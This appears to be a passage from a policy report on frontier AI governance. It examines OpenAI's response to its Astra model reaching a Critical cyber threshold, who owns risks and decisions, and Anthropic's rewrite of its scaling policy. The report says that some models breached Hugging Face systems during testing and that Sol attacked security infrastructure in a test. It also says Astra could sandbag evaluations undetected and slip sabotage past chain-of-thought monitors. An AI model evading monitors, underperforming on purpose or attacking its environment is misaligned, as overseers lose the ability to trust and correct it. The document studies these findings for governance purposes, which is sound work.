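That text contains two separate duties for a model at the Critical level. The table of thresholds commits OpenAI to halting further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Another passage requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development. A company could fulfil the first duty by writing down a standard, but the second requires protections that work. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but had not done so when Astra's test results came in. The framework's detailed examples of safeguards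 still covered only High.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. The framework has no category for a capability that can't be ruled out. The Safety Advisory Group can find that a model has crossed a threshold, find that it hasn't, or ask for deeper research. However, the framework does call for additional safeguards on models "forecasted to reach" Critical, so it is fair to say that it required tighter protection at this point, though whether it required a halt is arguable. OpenAI paused only the Astra work that did not yet meet its new security controls, which included isolated test environments and restricted network access. It also extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools).

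The framework did not require OpenAI to make the finding public, because its disclosure promises concern major deployments and Astra was still in development. The company also informed the US government voluntarily, according to a White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a broader slowdown on 18 August. For two weeks, the company had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that OpenAI had never before paused any part of development over safety concerns, and read the framework as having committed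 the company to pause at Critical.

The framework did not require the two-week pause, though. In July, other OpenAI models had breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during testing, and OpenAI later said it had paused training after that incident to harden its infrastructure, but the framework has no clause requiring a pause after an incident. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also presented the slowdown as a judgement. In a post quoted by Axios, he wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". The framework had more influence on OpenAI's decision to pause Astra work that fell short of the new controls, a measure it introduced as a response to the possible Critical finding.

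Some of the new safeguards went further than the framework required. OpenAI now required monitoring for all reinforcement learning, and for all tests involving tools, on any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. Sol was rated High for cyber capability, and at that level the framework requires safeguards against misaligned behaviour only in large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI estimated that monitoring would take about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system flagging concerning activity. In the most serious cases, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

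This rule is much tighter than the one in the framework. It has a time limit, it puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, and an auditor could check compliance from the logs. OpenAI can write such a rule for a training run because the alarm and the response are both well defined. It would be harder to write one for releasing a model, because that decision depends on how people outside the company will behave.

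In the same announcement, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company said the document no longer fitted the systems it was building. The 2025 framework had said only that OpenAI "expect[ed]" to make the update before it reached this point, so failing to do so broke no commitment.

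OpenAI restarted the large training run for future versions of Astra on 28 August. It disclosed this four days later in *Path to Astra* (2026) and said it had first put new safety and security requirements in place. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold. The framework required sufficient safeguards during this training if Astra was at the Critical level, but OpenAI had not yet concluded that it was. The framework also doesn't specify what evidence would justify a restart, so the company could choose the date and the conditions.

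On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. This part of the decision followed the policy's text closely. The threshold concerns working exploits for unknown flaws in hardened systems, and in expert-led tests Astra had combined previously unknown flaws to break out of a hardened browser and take full control of a hardened operating system.

OpenAI announced at the same time that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk for it to be released. The framework required the company to make this judgement but largely let it decide how. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for Sol. In another test, which tempted a model to attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving its task, Sol attempted the attack in 56% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI also restricted the most advanced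 cyber functions to a small group of testers at first.

These are large improvements, but the announcement gave none of the pass marks that the framework requires OpenAI to set for each safeguard. Without them, readers can't tell whether 91.5% is good enough, only that it is better than 59%. That depends largely on how many of the remaining 8.5% of requests the other layers would catch, such as the filters and the monitoring of risky accounts.

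OpenAI released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes evidence that counts against the safeguards. Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written chain of thought, the reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read. When testers pushed Astra to evade those monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection and sometimes get sabotage past them. OpenAI noted that these results came largely from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring, and that Astra violated restrictions less often than Sol overall. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The decision to release may well have been right, but a reviewer could have read the framework correctly and decided against release on the same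 evidence.

It is unclear whether the halt clause ever took effect. The formal Critical finding needed to trigger it didn't come until 1 September. The announcement that day included a section on the safeguards that Critical capabilities require, covering both misuse by people and unauthorised actions by the model. If that section counts as specifying a Critical standard, OpenAI met the condition for ending the halt on the day the halt would have begun. The framework doesn't specify whether the standard has to be public or how detailed it must be, so it is not clear that the section counts. In the system card, OpenAI described its duty as having safeguards even for internal deployment, without mentioning a halt. It also didn't cite rivals' models when it announced that the safeguards were sufficient, so it does not appear to have relied on the marginal risk clause.

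A stricter rule requiring a complete halt would also have stopped the safety and alignment work on Astra, which OpenAI moved to the more secure environments first so that it could resume. A drafter could write a rule that starts the halt as soon as the company cannot rule out that a model has reached the threshold, exempts a named list of safety work, and requires the company to publish the standard before any other training resumes. People would still have to judge whether the safeguards were good enough, but outsiders could at least see whether the company had stopped and what it had to do before starting again.

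OpenAI had not published the revised framework by early December 2026. Its 1 September announcement linked to the April 2025 version. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes OpenAI's safeguards for research, internal use and release, but does not replace the framework. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI's compliance document from May, is not the revision either, because it predates the promise. The next OpenAI model to reach Critical in any category will therefore come under the same halt clause unless the revision appears first.

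## Assigning responsibility for each risk and decision

A company can only carry out a halt clause if somebody has the job of invoking it. When OpenAI announced its first finding about Astra in August 2026, it wrote "we" throughout, so a reader can't tell who made the finding, who ordered the pause or who could have refused. Outsiders may not need the names, but staff need them before a result arrives because they may have only hours to act on it.

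A policy has to assign responsibility for both risks and decisions. A risk owner is responsible for keeping one risk within its limit for as long as the company runs the model. A decision-maker can approve, refuse or reverse a particular step, such as a release. A company may have an owner for biological risk who has no say over the launch date, or a chief executive who approves every launch while nobody tracks whether last year's biology filters still work.

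### How responsibility goes missing

A risk has no owner when several people work on it but none of them is responsible for resolving it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report of August 2003 is one of the best official accounts of this problem. In January that year, a piece of insulating foam struck the wing of the space shuttle Columbia about 82 seconds after launch. The shuttle broke up on re-entry sixteen days later, killing all seven astronauts. The report treated NASA's organisation as a cause of the accident alongside the foam.

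During the flight, engineers assessing the damage wanted pictures of the wing from military cameras. The chair of the mission management team asked who had a formal requirement for the pictures and ended the effort when nobody claimed one. The engineers' team had no clear charter and no clear reporting line to the managers running the flight. According to the board, the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when the normal rule was to prove that it was safe.

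If a risk at an AI company has no owner, the first sign is usually that people name a team or a committee when asked who is responsible for it. Another sign is a task that keeps appearing in meeting minutes with no person's name beside it.

Staff can also mistake an adviser for the decider. Suppose a safety committee reviews a launch and recommends going ahead with an extra filter. The product team records that the committee "approved" the launch, the committee assumes that an executive will weigh its advice, and the executive signs because the committee seems to have approved. Nobody has decided that the remaining risk is acceptable. Warning signs include minutes that use "reviewed", "cleared" and "approved" interchangeably, and an approval form with a box for the committee but none for the person who accepts the risk.

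A different problem arises when the person who has to ship a product also approves its safety. The Columbia board found that the shuttle programme, which was under pressure to keep to its schedule, also controlled the waivers that let it depart from technical requirements. The board recommended giving control of the requirements and all waivers to an independent engineering authority with no responsibility for schedule or cost. It also found that one official held several safety posts at once across the space centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters, so the same person was responsible for checks that looked separate on the organisation chart. At an AI developer, an auditor would check whether the same person signed both the launch request and the risk acceptance. A long run of launches without a refusal is weaker evidence of this conflict, because teams may be fixing problems before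 they ask for approval.

Responsibility can also be unclear when two companies share it. Microsoft, then OpenAI's largest investor, and OpenAI had a joint safety board that was supposed to review new models for serious risks before release. In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in Bing in India in 2022 without the board's approval. His account was second-hand, and a Microsoft spokesman disputed it when the newspaper reported it, saying that the India tests had not used OpenAI's models. Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025) also describes a test of GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval. In Hagey's account, OpenAI's independent directors found out only when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting.

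If these accounts are right, the joint board had the authority to approve a test but no way to prevent one. Microsoft could start the test on its own, and nobody had a clear duty to tell OpenAI's directors that Microsoft had skipped a step. Two companies can close this gap by having the developer withhold the working model until it receives the signed decision. Without such a control, each company's records tend to list the other as responsible for the review.

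OpenAI has since divided its legal duties between two of its companies. In its May compliance framework, it makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for following California's law and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for following the EU's Code of Practice. The Irish company's directors oversee systemic risk "for EU purposes". For details of who decides on releases, OpenAI refers readers to its Preparedness Framework, which gives that decision to the chief executive or the chief executive's designee. OpenAI doesn't state in the compliance framework whether the Irish directors could stop a European release that the chief executive had approved. They may have that power under company law or internal rules, but staff at both companies would want this settled before a disagreement over a launch.

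### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

Duties can also get lost in reorganisations. OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) summarised the report and later added OpenAI's reply. According to the newspaper, responsibility had passed to senior staff in existing teams, with separate owners for biological and cyber risk, and the company described the change as streamlining before a planned share sale. Nobody appeared to have lost their job.

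An OpenAI spokesperson rejected the description, saying "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" and that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. Constantin acknowledged that the outlet should have sought OpenAI's comment before publishing, and noted that OpenAI had not previously named the executive in charge of this work.

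The two sides disagree about whether a team still exists, but neither disputes that senior people each lead on one subject for biological and cyber risk. The change may have made it clearer who is responsible for those risks, because a named leader is easier to hold to account than a team. The three subjects in OpenAI's reply match the three Tracked Categories in its framework.

Constantin objected that no single team now had a full view of the risks. This matters most for risks that span all three subjects. For example, a model that deliberately underperforms in tests could make the results for biology, cyber and self-improvement unreliable at once. OpenAI lists this behaviour, and a model's ability to undermine its safeguards, among its Research Categories. The company's reply didn't mention who is responsible for them. The head of safety would be the natural choice, since all three leaders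 report to that post.

The compliance framework that OpenAI published in May leaves a smaller issue unresolved. It allows a Head of Preparedness to propose changes, along with the Head of Safety Systems, the Safety Advisory Group and several others. The August reply didn't mention that position either. An out-of-date job title is harmless if someone has taken over the duty, but it is one of the few signs outsiders can see when nobody has.

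No evidence has emerged that the reported reorganisation slowed OpenAI's response to Astra. The company reached its finding about a week after the reorganisation and published it the next day. To settle such a dispute, a company could publish a list of the old team's duties and who now holds each one.

### Two models for dividing the work

Banks and other large companies have long used a model called the three lines of defence. Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, applied it to AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023). The first line is the research and product teams, who own the risks their work creates. The second is specialists in risk management and compliance, who support those teams and monitor how they handle the risks. The third is internal audit, which tells the board whether the other two are working. Schuett argued that the model could help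 a company find risks that nobody was covering, make its risk management more effective and let its board oversee management better.

The EU's Code of Practice divides the work among four roles in much the same way. The Code's legal force comes later, but any company drafting a policy can use its allocation of roles.

| Role in the Code | What the holder answers for | Who might hold it | Closest match in the three lines |
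|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Whether the company's risk process works as a whole | A committee of the board, or an independent council | The board, which stands above the lines |
| Ownership | Managing the risk and responding to serious incidents | The head of research or product, with managers under them | Research and product teams |
| Support and monitoring | Helping the owners and checking what they do | A chief risk officer | Risk and compliance specialists |
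| Assurance | Telling the board whether the process is adequate | The head of internal audit, with outside auditors where appropriate | Internal audit |

The Code gives ownership of a risk to the executives whose work produces it, rather than to the safety team. A head of research can slow a training run or move staff from new features to safeguards. A safety team that owned the risk without those powers could be blamed for an accident but do little to prevent one. But the head of research also has strong reasons to play the risk down, so the Code's standard arrangement requires the executive in charge of support and monitoring to have no responsibility for research or products. It demands less of small companies, which may not have enough executives to keep the roles separate.

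Both models depend on the checks being independent. Suppose that each of three checks would catch 80% of serious errors. If they are independent, all three will miss an error only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But if the risk specialists and the auditors only read the research team's test results, they will miss every error that the research team misses, and the miss rate will rise to 20%, the same as with a single check.

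However, the people who best understand a new model are usually the ones who built it, so an independent reviewer may not know which test results look odd. Banks have had the same problem. Arndorfer and Minto (2015), in a paper for the Financial Stability Institute, traced past failures of the three lines partly to risk specialists who lacked independence from the business, and partly to specialists who lacked the skills to challenge it. An AI developer can reduce this conflict between independence and expertise by splitting tasks within a subject. For example, the researchers who train a model to refuse dangerous requests can also explain how the training works, while a separate group sets the pass mark and tests whether the training meets it.

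### Who can refuse and who can overrule

Published policies seldom follow either approach closely. The table shows what they specify about a decision to go ahead with a risky model. It covers the latest published policies from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which applies to Google DeepMind's models.

| Question | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google (April 2026) |
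|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives advice? | Internal reviewers and, usually, trusted outsiders | The Safety Advisory Group | Staff carrying out legal, compliance and safety reviews |
| Who decides? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a designated person | "The appropriate governance function" |
| Who else must agree? | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, if marginal risk plays a major role | Nobody | Not stated |
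| Who can overrule a decision to go ahead? | Not stated for ordinary decisions | The board | Not stated |
| Who appoints the advisers or the second approver? | Not stated | The chief executive or a designated person | Not stated |

Anthropic gives its Responsible Scaling Officer more formal power than OpenAI gives its advisers. The officer and the chief executive give final approval to each Risk Report, and together they decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and how to proceed with development and deployment. This seems to require both to agree, which would let the officer block a release. But Anthropic doesn't say what happens if they disagree, or who can appoint and dismiss the officer. If the chief executive can dismiss the officer, the officer may hesitate to block a release.

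The post also combines duties that both models for dividing roles would separate. The officer proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, oversees how staff carry it out, approves decisions under it, checks major contracts against it and receives reports of breaches, though staff can send those reports to someone else. A single officer who knows the whole policy can act quickly and consistently, but will often be judging the results of their own earlier decisions. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, so an executive who helped lead research also became one of the people who approve its safety. Under the Code's standard arrangement, a person in that position could own a risk but not be the executive who monitors it.

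The board and the Trust normally learn of a decision after the chief executive and the officer have made it. The exception for marginal risk arguments is a real check, because when such an argument plays a major role, people outside management have to accept it first. But Anthropic makes the officer responsible for "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", so one of the two people whose authority the rule limits may decide whether it applies. The approval is also tied to the periodic Risk Report, so if Anthropic relied on the same argument to release a model between reports, it isn't clear that the board and the Trust would have to approve first. A drafter could fix both problems by letting any one director or trustee call for a vote and by tying the vote to the release.

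OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which the chief executive or a designated person can accept or reject. OpenAI says its leaders can also make decisions without the group's participation, because the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The leaders appoint its members for one-year terms and choose its chair, who has the final say within the group. A member who often advised against launches could therefore lose the seat within a year without anyone having to give a reason.

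OpenAI's arrangement makes it clear who decides, and it stops a committee from avoiding a hard question by never reaching a conclusion. Staff who find a dangerous flaw in a released model shouldn't have to wait for a meeting before fixing it. However, OpenAI's wording covers every decision, including decisions to release. A narrower clause could let leaders act without the group when they restrict a model, but require the group's written advice when they release one or relax its safeguards.

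OpenAI can also assign the decision to almost anyone. The framework doesn't prevent the chief executive from designating the head of product, who would then both ship the model and accept its risks. The main safeguard is the board. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. On paper, this is stronger than anything Anthropic's policy gives its board for an ordinary release. But OpenAI sets no deadline for informing the committee and doesn't require a pause during a review. After a release, the board could withdraw a model that customers reach through OpenAI's servers, but it could not recall one whose weights OpenAI had published.

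If OpenAI's advisory group recommended against a launch and the chief executive went ahead, the company would document the group's reasoning, and employees could ask for a summary of the recommendation, within limits for sensitive information. The company would tell the public its reasons for launching, but it doesn't promise to disclose that its advisers had objected. Publishing any overruled recommendation within a fixed time would discourage the chief executive from overruling advisers carelessly, without removing the power to do so.

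Google's framework has become less specific about who decides. In February 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) gave three examples of bodies that would approve the response when a model reached an alert threshold: its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. It also made the AGI Safety Council responsible for periodically reviewing how the company carried out the framework. By September 2025 the *Frontier Safety Framework* left it to "the appropriate governance function" to decide whether a model's safeguards were adequate.

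The April 2026 version added a section on governance, in which Google says it has clearly defined responsibilities and allocated them across all levels of the organisation. The section names no post, council or committee. Google may well have a precise list internally, but outsiders can't check it, and if a launch went wrong they couldn't tell whether the right body had approved it. A company of Google's size reorganises often, so a list of councils in the framework would soon go out of date. Google could keep the framework general and publish the current names on a separate page, with the date of each change.

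### A responsibility table for one threshold crossing

The table below is illustrative and doesn't describe any real company's rules. It covers one case, in which a model still in training scores above the alert level on a test of biological weapons capability. Times are measured from when the head of capability testing sees the result.

| Time limit | Who answers for the step | What that person does | Who can object, and who settles it | If the limit passes |
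|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | Head of capability testing | Reports the result to the biology risk owner and the chief risk officer | Nobody can hold back the report | Any tester may send it |
| 24 hours | Biology risk owner (a research director) | Pauses training and limits the model to named testing and safety staff | The chief risk officer can tighten the limits | The head of security cuts off access |
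| Day 3 | Chief risk officer | Records that the model has crossed the threshold, has not crossed it, or might have | The risk owner or the advisory group can object; the board's risk committee settles it | The company treats the threshold as crossed |
| Day 8 | Biology risk owner | Proposes safeguards, with a pass mark and a test result for each | The chief risk officer can send the plan back | The pause continues |
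| Day 10 | Chair of the safety advisory group | Gives the chief executive written advice, including any dissent | Nobody outside the group can edit it | The pause continues until the advice arrives or the board's risk committee waives it |
| Day 14 | Chief executive | Decides whether training resumes, and on what conditions | The chief risk officer can refuse; only the board's risk committee can overrule the refusal | The pause continues |
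| Day 21 | Chair of the board's risk committee | Leads the committee in confirming or reversing the decision, before training resumes | The full board can reverse the committee | The pause continues |
| Day 50 | Head of internal audit | Compares the records with this table and reports to the board | Managers can comment but not edit | The committee hires an outside auditor |

Suppose the head of testing sees the score at 10:00 on a Monday. By Thursday morning the chief risk officer has recorded that the model might have crossed the threshold, which under this company's rules has the same effect as a crossing. The next Tuesday the biology risk owner proposes safeguards, including a test of whether an employee could copy the model's weights. The security team must stop all 20 attempts to pass, but it stops only 18. That Thursday the advisory group votes five to two in favour of resuming under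 close supervision.

The following Monday, two weeks after the result, the chief executive agrees with the majority. The chief risk officer refuses because the company has missed its own pass mark. The chief executive can't settle the matter alone, so it goes to the board's risk committee, which has another week to decide. The committee may accept two failures out of 20 for a short, supervised training run, or it may insist on a fix. Either way, the records will show who wanted to go ahead, who objected and who made the final decision.

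At most steps, a missed deadline leaves the model paused or leads to tighter restrictions. Otherwise, someone who wanted to resume could wait for a busy colleague to miss the deadline. However, a false alarm could hold up training for three weeks. The company can shorten this delay by setting tighter deadlines, or by letting the chief risk officer end the pause on day 3 when there is good evidence that the model hasn't crossed the threshold. An officer who does so should have to tell the board's risk committee, because ending the pause early is the easiest way to avoid the later steps.

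A company that prefers OpenAI's approach could change the table's row for day 14 so that the chief executive can overrule the chief risk officer in writing. The board's risk committee should then receive the written reasons before training resumes. This gives the chief executive more freedom than the version above, but still prevents an override without the committee's knowledge.

The company should name a current employee for each role in the table, and a deputy who has the same authority when that person is away. If a subsidiary has its own legal duties, as OpenAI's Irish company does, the table should state when its directors receive the result and what they can stop. The company should not abolish, merge or leave vacant a listed post until a successor has accepted its duties in writing. That rule would have resolved most of the questions about OpenAI's Preparedness team.

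The easiest way to find mistakes in such a table is to run a drill. A company could send out a made-up test result on a Friday evening while the chief risk officer is on leave, and see whether the deputy knows what to do. In its April 2025 revision, OpenAI lowered the priority of safety drills in favour of continuously attacking its own safeguards to find weaknesses. Attacks that test whether a filter works won't show whether the deputy has the authority to keep a model offline until Monday.

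## Changing the policy

Companies write risk policies for models that nobody has built yet, so parts of them turn out to be wrong. When Anthropic wrote its first policy in 2023, language models were essentially chat interfaces. By the 2026 rewrite, Anthropic noted, they could browse the web, run code and act on their own over many steps. Leaving a policy unchanged is also risky, as OpenAI found when it received Astra's test results before updating its framework.

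A developer can usually rewrite its own risk policy. Unlike a supplier, which needs the customer's agreement to drop a clause from a contract, a developer can drop a voluntary commitment by following its own amendment procedure, so the strength of the commitment depends on how demanding that procedure is.

### Amendment procedures

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no veto over the text. Under version 2.2, which took effect in May 2025, Anthropic had to update the public text "before any changes take effect". Version 3.0 loosened this to "prior to or on" the effective date. Neither version's clause sets a minimum notice period, and version 3.0 took effect on the day Anthropic announced it.

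Anthropic logs changes to its policy and sometimes publishes a redline, a copy of the new text with every change marked. Its web page lists redlines for all four revisions since version 3.0, and an earlier copy of that page lists one for version 2.2. Anthropic lists none for versions 2.0 and 3.0, the two largest rewrites. A redline of a complete rewrite would be almost unreadable, but Anthropic could have published a table showing what happened to each old commitment.

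OpenAI amends its framework through much the same process it uses to approve a launch. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the proposal and makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide. The board can reverse their decision, but the change doesn't need its approval first. California law now requires large developers to publish and justify material changes to their policies.

### What version 3.0 replaced

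In version 2.2, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk "below acceptable levels". If testing couldn't show that a model was safely below a threshold, the company would treat the model as having crossed it.

Anthropic also set out what it would do if it could not immediately put the required level 3 safeguards in place. It would first look for interim measures that gave the same assurance. If there were none, it would withdraw the model from customers or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until its security met the standard.

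The promise always had an exception. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund describe how Anthropic broadened it. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. From October 2024, it could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards and posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. This clause was in a footnote, and many readers took the promise to be unconditional.

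Anthropic encouraged that reading even when it dropped the promise. In version 3.0, it described the old policy as applying "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same", which does not account for the footnote.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Levels 3 and 4 in the table are Anthropic's AI Safety Levels.

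| Situation | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0, company plan | Version 3.0, industry recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model helps novices make known chemical or biological weapons | Level 3 safeguards | Maintain or improve the level 3 protections already in place | A strong argument that neither misuse nor theft of the model makes catastrophe significantly more likely |
| A model helps expert teams make new ones | Level 4 safeguards expected, but not defined | Extend level 3 protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on detecting threats | The same argument to a higher standard, probably with security against state-level thieves |
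| A model dramatically speeds up AI research | At least level 4 security, against state-level thieves | Security research, full logging of AI development, alignment tests and outside review of Risk Reports | As above, plus protection against malicious insiders and an argument that models lack dangerous goals |
| The safeguards are not ready | Interim measures, or else withdrawal, deletion or a pause | Delay only in two scenarios that depend on competitors | Not stated |

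Anthropic kept its existing protections, so the immediate effect on users was small, but it gave up the promise of stronger protections later. It explained this shift openly but did not mention the pause in its announcement.

Anthropic also dropped some smaller duties without mentioning them in the announcement. Under version 2.2, the chief executive and the officer had to tell the board and the Trust about a decision to deploy before going ahead. Now they inform both bodies promptly after approving a Risk Report. Anthropic also dropped its promises to notify the US government when a model needed more than level 2 protection, and to run exercises for emergencies such as a pause in training. It may still do these things under other documents, such as its legal compliance framework. Williams and Freund noticed that Anthropic had also removed nuclear and radiological weapons from the policy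 without explanation.

### The Frontier Safety Roadmap

Anthropic introduced the Risk Report and the Frontier Safety Roadmap to make up for the weaker promise. The Roadmap lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and public policy. Staff, the board and the Trust can read it in full, and the public gets a redacted version. Anthropic reports on its progress toward the goals and keeps old versions online.

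The goals vary greatly in difficulty. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that it had met two of them by launching "moonshot" research projects on security and finishing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. A company can meet goals like these by starting a project or finishing a document, whether or not its models become any safer.

The goal of beating bug bounty participants at finding jailbreaks was harder, and Anthropic had set it with only "moderate confidence". Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company reached it on 6 October, almost three months early. Anthropic built an automated system and compared its results with those from bounties run on the company's biological weapons filters between April and September. Anthropic judged the comparison itself, but it has kept the goal's original wording and target date online,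 so outsiders can see whether it lowered the goal.

### The collective action argument

Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite is that a careful company that stops alone may only let careless ones take the lead. It gives the same reason for its clauses on competitors. In its announcement, Anthropic also said that three developments had made the old policy hard to keep.

The first was that tests had not produced clear answers. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the end. The second was that the US government had turned towards competitiveness and away from safety rules. The third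 was that one company could not meet the strictest security requirements alone. The research organisation RAND describes its top level of protection for model weights as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

Anthropic decided against defining levels 4 and 5 so loosely that it could easily comply, because doing so would have undermined the policy's purpose.

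The argument is convincing about safeguards that no company can build alone, but less so about the pause, because a company can always stop training, even if that is expensive. Whether stopping would make the world safer depends on how close its rivals are and how they would respond. Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", and the old footnote already covered that situation.

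Williams and Freund identify the more important change, which is to the default. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and could lower them if rivals were careless. Now it starts from lighter safeguards and adds more if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. The collective action problem justifies an exception to a strict rule, but it doesn't show that the lighter rule should be the default.

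Williams and Freund also argue that a company that blames a collective problem should push harder for regulation to solve it. Anthropic has since pushed harder. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reported that the October Roadmap includes a plan for policy proposals on the speed of AI development.

### Karnofsky's account from inside

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended the change mainly on other grounds in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Writing in a personal capacity, he said that the old policy had design flaws that were distorting the company's safety work. He had worked with METR on the original idea in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025.

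He credited the policy with Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks. Building them required engineers, product teams, customer staff and outside partners to cooperate, and he believed the defences would have been less robust without something like it. Level 4 didn't motivate people in the same way. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant thresholds within two years, and protecting model weights from states looked impossible in that time unless the company paused, potentially for years.

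This put "an enormous amount of pressure" on staff to find that models had not crossed those thresholds. Karnofsky didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls, but he had felt the pressure himself. He preferred ambitious but achievable goals, arguing that a runner goes faster chasing a personal best than a world record. He expected embarrassment, annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews to be enough to make staff take the Roadmap seriously.

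His account should be taken seriously because he saw the old rule in use and what he admits is awkward for his employer. But any rule with serious consequences puts pressure on the people who apply it, and removing the consequences is only one remedy. Anthropic could instead have kept the pause and asked an independent body to decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. It objected that no well-established organisations did this kind of review. METR has since reviewed parts of two Risk Reports, so the objection is weaker than it was in February.

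Karnofsky also predicted that Anthropic would find it easier to be honest about risk once honesty had less serious consequences for the company. Some evidence supports this. Zinner reports that an amended prospectus said Anthropic "may imminently meet" its research threshold, and in the next amendment, on 10 November, the company declared that it had done so. Under version 2.2, such a declaration could have had far more serious consequences. But a company can face legal claims for leaving an important fact out of a prospectus, so the less demanding policy may not be the reason Anthropic was open about this.

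### Critics and later evidence

Williams and Freund started out "rather negative" about the rewrite and became more positive, partly because they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause. They thought Anthropic could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it openly and add other measures. They preferred the third option. The second would have rewarded the company for arguing that its own contribution to the risk was small, even when it wasn't.

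Anthropic could also have kept a smaller promise, such as a pause of a few weeks while the board reviewed the evidence, without losing much ground to rivals. Williams and Freund suggest commitments that would be easy to meet but that Anthropic left out, including minimum staffing for Roadmap goals and a requirement that the board approve the deployment of models above a certain capability.

They concluded that the value of the change would depend on how Anthropic carried it out and how other companies reacted. Anthropic's record on transparency is mixed so far. In November METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk but not most of its key evidence, which Anthropic said it redacted to avoid helping other developers move faster. The public can therefore check only part of the reasoning behind METR's independent assessment.

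The Future of Life Institute found that other companies have also weakened their pledges to pause. Anthropic's rewrite can't have caused all of these changes, because OpenAI added its exception for rivals' conduct earlier, in April 2025.

The institute has become more critical of Anthropic since the company declared it had met the research threshold. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that the institute and its chair, Max Tegmark, criticised the company for racing towards AI that can build itself. For anyone who shares this view, the obvious remedy is to restore the old promise.

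Restoring version 2.2 word for word would achieve less than it seems, because it would bring back level 4 safeguards that Anthropic never fully defined, along with the footnote that let the company lower them. Anthropic might soon have to choose between pausing and using the footnote. A reversal would be worth more if it specified the safeguards and gave that decision to someone independent. Still, as Williams and Freund point out, breaking the old promise would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps regulators, whereas admitting to high risk in a report under the new documents probably won't.

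On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), its chief executive announced the pause and proposed principles for legislation. Anthropic had not promised to pause, which supports Karnofsky's view that a company can act cautiously without binding itself in advance. But Anthropic chose when to stop, and no rule in its policy determines when it may start again.

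### Smaller revisions

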